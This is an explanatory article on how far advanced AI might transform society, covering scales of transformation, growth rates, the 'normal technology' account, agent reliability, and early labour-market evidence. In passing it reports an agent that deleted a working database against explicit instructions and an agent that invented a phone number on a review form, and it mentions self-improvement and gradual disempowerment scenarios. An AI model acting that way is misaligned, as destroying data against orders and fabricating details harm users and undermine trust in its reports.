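# How far advanced AI might change human society and humanity's place in the world

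## How large a change counts as transformative

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques for making machines behave intelligently, for instance by writing software or answering questions in ordinary language. People who study it mostly agree that it will change human society, but they disagree widely about how much. Some expect its effects to be about as large as those of electricity, which took decades to spread and left people in charge. Others expect a change larger than the Industrial Revolution, after which humans would no longer be the most capable or most powerful beings on Earth. The dispute covers economic growth, wages, the pace of research, and the standing of people beside machines that can outdo them.

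"Transformative AI" is the usual name for AI that brings a very large change, but writers apply it to changes of very different sizes, so comparing predictions requires fixing a scale first. In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used the term for a change on the scale of the invention of farming. In 2018 the consultancy Deloitte published a report on how AI was transforming finance.

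### Three levels of change

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) proposed a scale with three levels. Every level requires the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even one with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this condition because so much now depends on it that trying to abolish it would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how big it is relative to its time).

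Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain. The historical parallel is nuclear weapons, which changed how great powers reasoned about war but didn't spread through the rest of the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could have similar effects through wider use, without further technical advances.

Transformative AI, the middle level, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy.

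To count as radically transformative, AI must cause change that is extreme as well as broad. It would alter the long-run trends historians use to track human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions are comparable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years on logarithmic axes, which compress large differences. Even on these axes, both lines steepen sharply at the Industrial Revolution. No other technological change had such a broad effect on both measures.

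The scale has weaknesses, several of which its creators point out. No single technology clearly produced a radical change. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to it, and clusters of inventions seem to have produced the change together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may itself be a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robot learning. The boundaries between levels are also unclear, since "narrow" would poorly describe the effect of AI surveillance if it made authoritarian governments impossible to remove. Finally, a change at one level need not lead to a change at the next. Nuclear weapons never led to a broader transformation, at least not directly, and a radical change might come without a smaller one to serve as a warning.

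### Open Philanthropy's stricter definition

Open Philanthropy reserved "transformative" for the top of this scale. Its 2016 definition covers only AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) conceded that most people who came across the definition understandably misread it.

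Muehlhauser thought people underestimated what Open Philanthropy meant by "comparable to the industrial revolution", partly because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was then in wide circulation. People who use that phrase count later waves of industrial technology, including computing, as the second and third industrial revolutions, and expect AI to start the fourth. A reader with that sequence in mind thinks of something like the arrival of computers. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original Industrial Revolution exceeds everything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the two world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions. A fourth revolution the size of the second or third would therefore fall well short of what Open Philanthropy had in mind.

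Other tests differ, and some are looser. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, adopts the broad phrase "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". It also lists a more concrete proposal, that AI should account for most of the world's full-time jobs or for more than half of all wages. Machines draw no wages, so applying the wage test would mean putting a price on their work. The paper also mentions a Microsoft threshold of $100 billion in profit. This is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a company could pass it without society changing much.

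From here on, "transformative AI" has Open Philanthropy's stricter sense unless an author plainly means something smaller.

### General-purpose technology, AGI and superintelligence

Economists call the technologies on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level general-purpose technologies. Such a technology starts out with much room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and many effects beyond the industry that first adopted it. The steam engine and the computer are standard examples. Productivity gains often arrive late, because people must first make other inventions around the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in this class and expect it to spread at the pace of its predecessors, a view they call "normal technology".

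The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what an AI system can do, regardless of how society uses it. AGI usually means AI that can do virtually every cognitive task at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, defining AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI under this definition would be superhuman at much of what it did, since current systems already outperform people at many things.

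Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, or whole organisations of them, at virtually every cognitive task. The DeepMind threshold, described by Genewein and colleagues, is very high. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The technology is fixed at 2010 because humans can do more with better tools. Without a fixed date, a sufficiently patient group could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so a comparison with "humans" in general would have no fixed level.

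To define intelligence more formally, they borrow the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute the score in practice, but it is useful conceptually because it makes intelligence a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are regions without sharp boundaries.

AGI and transformative AI are distinct, and neither guarantees the other. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might be a normal technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet. Conversely, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that a collection of separate AI services could take over most economically relevant tasks even if none of them were generally intelligent.

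Falling costs could also produce much of the change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and a little under $1,000 after ten, even if the best systems did not improve. They expect this to turn today's machine abilities into a commodity. But they also say the fall in costs might matter less than it seems, because the most useful work may need ever larger models, and attackers and defenders in computer security would both spend their savings on more AI.

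### Growth rates as a yardstick

The scale can be measured in terms of economic growth. If an economy grows by a fraction g each year, it is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, and ln(1 + g) is close to g when g is small, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in percent.

Economic figures for farming societies are reconstructed from population estimates and rough guesses at income per person. In a 2000 paper on long-run growth, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, which implies growth of less than 0.1% a year. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820 (doubling in some 230 years), 0.9% between 1820 and 1870 (about 78 years), and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913 (about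 33 years). The world economy now grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

Economists who write about explosive growth usually mean economic growth of 30% a year or more. At 30%, the economy would double about every 2.6 years and reach almost fourteen times its original size in ten years. At 3%, the same expansion would take about 89 years.

By these figures, a change "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" might mean another tenfold rise in growth. Growth rose from about 0.3% in the centuries just before industrialisation to 3% today, and a move from 3% to 30% would be a second step of the same proportion. The comparison depends heavily on the baseline, however. Measured against Hanson's figure for the farming era as a whole, the step to modern growth was nearer fortyfold, which makes 30% look less unprecedented than the word "explosive" suggests.

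Economic output is only one measure of change. The invention of nuclear weapons changed world politics without a visible jump in growth. A society could also grow at 30% a year while most of its members lost their say in how it was run, and growth figures alone would not show that loss.

### Size, speed and control

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from not separating how large the change is, how fast it comes, and whether humans stay in charge.

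The Industrial Revolution was a large change, but it took about a century in Britain. Muehlhauser suggests that by 1810 the eventual transformation may have been all but guaranteed, although most of its effects on the world still lay ahead. When Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, it meant that such a change might be locked in within a few decades. It left open when people would feel the full effects, so a forecast of this kind can be right while daily life still looks fairly ordinary.

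Speed matters even if AI changes society no more than electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI can run on existing information technology, so its effects might reach that scale much sooner. Entrepreneurs had time to find new uses for the workers displaced by earlier general-purpose technologies, but they might not in a faster transition of the same size. Genewein and colleagues question whether there would be a single transition. They argue that if AI progress keeps accelerating after AGI, society may face a series of transformative changes, with breakthroughs in one science after another.

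Whether humans stay in control is a separate question from how large the change is. A very large change could leave people firmly in charge, as industrialisation did. It could also leave some people in charge of everyone else, which is the worry about surveillance. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a third possibility, in which people slowly lose influence, without a machine revolt, as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state.

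| Account | How large? | How fast? | Do humans stay in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Like electricity or the internet | Decades | Yes |
| Explosive growth | Growth about ten times today's | Output doubles in under three years, once it begins | Growth models mostly leave this open |
| Superintelligence | Larger than the Industrial Revolution | Years | In serious doubt |
| Gradual disempowerment | Deep change in economy, culture and state | Step by step | Less and less, without a revolt |
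| Series of changes after AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Possibly several transformations | Uncertain, perhaps accelerating | Outside their scope |

A person can hold views from more than one row. Someone could accept both the growth forecast and the normal technology view of control, or expect slow adoption and still fear disempowerment.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

AI systems now do long tasks well when a computer can check the result, but do much worse when the work calls for judgment. The research nonprofit METR measures progress with a 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks. The 95%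 confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted METR's test. METR added longer tasks in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put Astra at 166. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Real work inside an AI company is also harder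 for models than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is close to the 50% success rate behind METR's week-long figure, but on tasks at least ten times shorter.

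## The normal technology account: how capability becomes everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed the normal technology account in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities are improving quickly, but argue that better capabilities only begin a longer process in which every later step has its own speed limit. They predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades to arrive.

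### Four steps, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Innovation turns those methods into products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, laws and customs to change.

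Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gave each step its own measure and its own speed limits.

| Step | Example from programming | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | Capable models aren't yet reliable products |
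| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety comes first in risky work |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

The steps also slow one another. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Slow adoption therefore slows innovation. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades.

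Diffusion is the hardest step to predict, because it often needs many parties to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernising are plain. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell makes the same point about AI, arguing that buying more Nvidia chips won't speed up changes that depend on people.

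### A sepsis alarm in the hospital

A hospital alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, shows all four steps. The invention was a set of machine-learning methods that find warning signs in patient records. The innovation came when Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, used such methods to build an alarm.

In *AI in healthcare*, Bjarnason relays an account from one health system that used a tool to detect sepsis. The health system's chief medical information officer put the ratio of false alarms to true ones at about 30 to 1, so staff who answered every alarm would have found sepsis about 3% of the time. Bjarnason considers the tool to have been essentially unusable in the form the vendor intended. It became useful only after the health system assigned a dedicated team to monitor the alarms and warn other staff when a patient seemed to be in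 danger.

Diffusion then depends on whether other hospitals will pay for such a team. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, whose group has used AI to find patients at high risk of sepsis, explain that the financial effect of such tools depends on how insurers pay the hospital. AI that prevents procedures and treatments can cost a hospital money when insurers pay a fee for each service, but it can pay for itself under contracts that reward good results. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices also limit how far doctors can hand decisions to a machine.

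Medicine also provides evidence of faster change. According to City Journal, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved roughly 40 clinical AI systems ten years ago and has now approved more than 1,200, most of them for reading medical scans. Regulation has evidently not kept these products off the market. But approval is part of the innovation step, and the count doesn't show how often doctors use the products or whether patients do better.

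Radiology, the specialty with most of those products, was also the subject of a famous forecast that proved wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Medical schools were still training them eight years later, according to *Health care has been slow to adopt Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by CPSO, which regulates doctors in Ontario. Narayanan adds that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, though apparently no one has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

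### The gap between capability and reliability

Staff couldn't rely on the sepsis alarm, even though it was able to detect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap between capability and reliability holds back many AI products, especially agents, AI systems that use software tools to act on their own. For instance, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a working database against explicit instructions.

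Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the gap. They took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask four things of a system:

- Consistency: it gives the same result when the same task comes up again.
- Robustness: it keeps working when conditions are poor.
- Predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
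- Safety: its failures do limited damage.

They broke these down into twelve metrics, each designed to be independent of accuracy. For the consistent outcomes metric, for example, an agent attempts each task several times. Its score is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does one that it always fails, because users at least know what to expect. A task that it solves half the time scores 0, and one that it solves four times in five scores only 0.36.

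The team tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. One consists of general assistant tasks and the other simulates customer service. The researchers ran tasks repeatedly, reworded the instructions, deliberately made the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from all the leading developers had similar scores.

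Kapoor and Narayanan give more detail on an earlier draft, which covered 14 models, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%. Most agents coped well with server crashes but did much worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On one benchmark, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. If an agent is right nine times in ten but gives no sign of which answer is wrong, someone has to check all ten.

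Kapoor and Narayanan list several ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and they call the findings tentative. Reliability might also stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. They think unsupervised work in high-stakes settings would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, however, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. Finally, if the recent trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. On that assumption, if it took two years to get from 90% to 99%, it would take six to get from 90% to 99.99%. They offer no data to support the assumption, and much of their forecast for agents depends on it.

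### Why a test score is not a job

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Narayanan's example of a test that lacks construct validity for AI is the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. AI can pass the exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

In April 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with 15 other researchers, explained why they expect AI benchmarks in general to have this problem. A benchmark task needs a precise description and an answer that a computer can check. Developers need the same things to train a model by rewarding success, so models improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Benchmarks also leave out many of the difficulties of real work, such as vague instructions and unexpected events. For instance, many AI solutions to software tasks pass a benchmark's automatic tests but would not satisfy the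 project's maintainers.

But benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent may fail only because a website requires proof that it is human. The group therefore proposed "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long task in the real world and people help it past incidental obstacles. For its first trial, the group asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

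The agent succeeded, but it made two errors of its own. It lost track of where it had stored its login details and needed human help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only about $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers had warned Apple a month before publishing the result, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

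This was a single trial of a simple app, but it weakens one version of the argument about benchmarks. The agent managed nearly all of the form-filling and the company's review process, the sort of untidy work that benchmarks omit. Because benchmarks have poor construct validity, real ability may be higher or lower than their scores suggest.

### How factories took up electricity

The standard historical example of diffusion, the last step, is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in a 1990 paper to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

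In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, and belts and pulleys carried the power from the shaft to each machine. When electricity arrived, most owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft, so they could lay out the factory to suit the flow of work. The new layouts often required new buildings and new ways of managing people.

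*The Installation Trap* gives figures for US manufacturing that show the delay. Electric motors supplied 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Between 1899 and 1919, the growth rate of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) barely changed. In the decade after 1919, productivity grew by 5.3% a year, enough to raise output from the same inputs by about two thirds.

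Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with large gains only after organisations have rebuilt their work around it. The timing of the surge fits their view but doesn't prove that redesign caused it, because much else changed in American industry after the First World War. The comparison may also overstate how long AI's gains will take. Factory owners had to wait until it made sense to replace expensive buildings and machines, whereas most firms that adopt AI already own the computers they need. But their contracts, job descriptions and legal duties may take as long to change as factory floors did.

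### What "normal" does not mean

The word "normal" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would ideally have called their essay "AI as Technology", but wanted the title to signal an alternative to treating AI as an exception to history. In a July 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan said AI might be as transformative as electricity or the industrial revolutions. He expects it to do for cognitive work what earlier technologies did for mechanical work.

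Calling AI "normal" does not mean that its effects are predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the spread of AI companions took most observers by surprise, while widely predicted harms such as the manipulation of elections had not materialised by September 2025. They think technical progress is easier to foresee than its social effects. As an example, they cite a forecast of the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own improvement. They found the forecast's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its social ones mostly wrong, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded the second point.

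The account also doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Interest in it surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By the same reasoning, they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt the account.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents its thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat the technology. It presents AI as a tool that people can and should control. It rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species and describes superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent. The prediction is an estimate of the median outcome, with no probabilities attached.

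### Software that reaches everyone at once

One objection to the comparison with electricity is that software needs no wires or motors, so a developer can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. People who expect rapid change often cite ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a capability available is not the same as diffusion, and that access matters less than how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day, according to the 2025 guide. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the chart of ChatGPT's early growth misleading, because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with services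 that began by invitation or subscription. They add that two months is too short for people to reorganise their work.

Proponents of the normal technology account concede that instant deployment has removed one source of delay and probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think diffusion feels much faster than it is because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it. High prices and slow connections delayed that decision for years in the early days of the internet.

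The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence of slow-changing habits than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that GPT-5 dramatically raised the use of thinking models by choosing automatically between quick and slow answers. They rightly treat this as proof that product design matters. But it also means that the earlier low use was partly due to a poorly designed menu, an obstacle OpenAI removed for all its users with one release.

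Their reply also covers only part of AI's effects. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker who misuses AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their argument for staying calm about misuse depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, and a reader can agree with them about the economy and still doubt that defenders will keep up.

### Whether better AI could remove the bottlenecks

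A more serious challenge is that a sufficiently general AI might remove the obstacles to its own adoption by designing the products, teaching the users, checking its own work and helping to run the companies. Mounk raised a version of this in the Persuasion interview. He argued that existing companies are hard to reform and need a person to take the blame when things go wrong, but new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger change in the end. The writer Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, emphasises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

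Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. A better sepsis model, for example, doesn't change how insurers pay hospitals. They therefore don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and they think AI researchers are nowhere near achieving it.

Their most detailed evidence comes from programming, where AI is most capable and regulation is light. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that someone will answer for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They conclude that AI has sped up execution but left the human bottlenecks in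 deciding and delivering. They also argue that as AI becomes able to make some decisions, those decisions stop giving a company an edge over its rivals, and people move on to harder ones. This is also their best answer to Mounk's argument about companies built around AI, since those companies would still compete on the decisions AI couldn't yet make.

The GitHub figures show that something other than writing code limits releases, but not that the limit is permanent. Testing and checking take human time partly because today's AI makes unpredictable mistakes, so more reliable AI would need less of both. A better model would likewise solve only some of the sepsis alarm's problems, since it would produce fewer false alarms but couldn't change the hospital's income.

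The limits that would remain even with better AI are mostly rules and choices, such as liability law and the insistence that a person be accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies can and should keep these limits, so this part of their reply is a recommendation as well as a forecast. Firms or governments under competitive pressure might abandon them. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

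### Whether the thesis claims enough

Calling AI normal might seem to claim very little if it may change the world as much as electricity did. Mounk told Narayanan that a change on that scale still felt "pretty abnormal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's points about benchmarks, reliability and slow diffusion, but argues that they use these points to understate AI's impact.

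Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the complaint. In their 2025 guide, they describe the thesis as a very weak claim that many readers will find almost tautological. They say it is worth stating because the superintelligence account contradicts it. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan said the difference matters because ordinary measures, such as helping people retrain, would come too late if AI transformed the economy within a year or two, but could work if the change took decades.

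The thesis therefore makes a substantive claim about speed and control, though it is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. They offer some narrower predictions, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Since they say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, the main evidence for or against it has to come from how people use AI and what changes as a result.

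## What AI has changed so far in work and daily life

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI has become part of everyday life for hundreds of millions of people. Its measured effects are large in some areas, such as how much code programmers write, but hard to detect in others, such as total employment.

### How many people and firms use AI

By July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, used ChatGPT every week, according to an analysis of OpenAI's own records in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI.

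Figures for firms start much lower and are harder to compare over time. Only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI when the Census Bureau first asked them in September 2023, according to the think tank Employ America. The bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it widened the question to any business function, so a firm that used AI only for marketing could now count as a user. Any rise across that date therefore reflects both real adoption and the new wording.

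Managers seem to use AI routinely. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms in mid-2026, and 67% of respondents used AI at least several times a week. Large firms are overrepresented in their sample.

People can use AI often without producing much more. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier trained to spot AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 programmers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new US functions in the programming language Python, but that this had raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

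### From more code to more software

The gains are easiest to trace in programming, because programmers leave a record at each step. They save a set of changes as a commit, then open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. Finally, they publish a release, which is a packaged version for people to use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the GitHub study behind Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about software engineers, measured these steps between 2022 and 2026. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task unattended. The table shows the combined effect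 of adopting all three.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Interactive agents alone increased lines of code eightfold, which matches the rise that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, but they increased releases by only 20%.

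Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work at the later steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next, so more of one barely makes up for a lack of the other. For example, if the two inputs have equal weight, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the work arriving from the earlier step and H is human effort. With H fixed at 1, raising A from 1 to 2.8 lifts output from 1 to about 1.24, and raising A without limit lifts it only to about 1.26.

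The growth in new software also hasn't led people to use more of it. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. Books show a similar pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

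### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company, using records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools.

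Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. In the researchers' main estimate, AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

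The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that the target did not lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, so organisations with decades of old software may gain less.

Code review came under strain as pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

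This suggests that the human bottleneck is not fixed. The company got past the limit on reviewers' time by shifting some of the checking from people to machines. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, though that measure would miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal setting for AI and treat its gains as an upper bound.

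### Jobs for young workers

The strongest sign that AI has affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by how far language models could do their tasks.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did elsewhere (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but haven't dismissed more. The falls are concentrated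 in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Government records offer some support. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

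Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in the junior share of hires. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely those that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, put the rank correlation between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work at 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hires between occupations with low and high exposure. When Lambert and Schindler put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI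 mostly disappeared. Firms that had actually offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors.

Remote work also fits the timing of the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out.

But remote work doesn't fully explain the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 18 percentage points to 15. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut it to 9 points. With all the adjustments together, the gap was 8 points, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The effect of education is hard to interpret because AI is good at the kind of written-down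 knowledge that degrees teach. Education could be the true cause of the gap, or AI could be causing it by affecting jobs that rely on that knowledge.

The two explanations may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate routine tasks that machines could handle. If so, it may be impossible to divide the decline cleanly between them.

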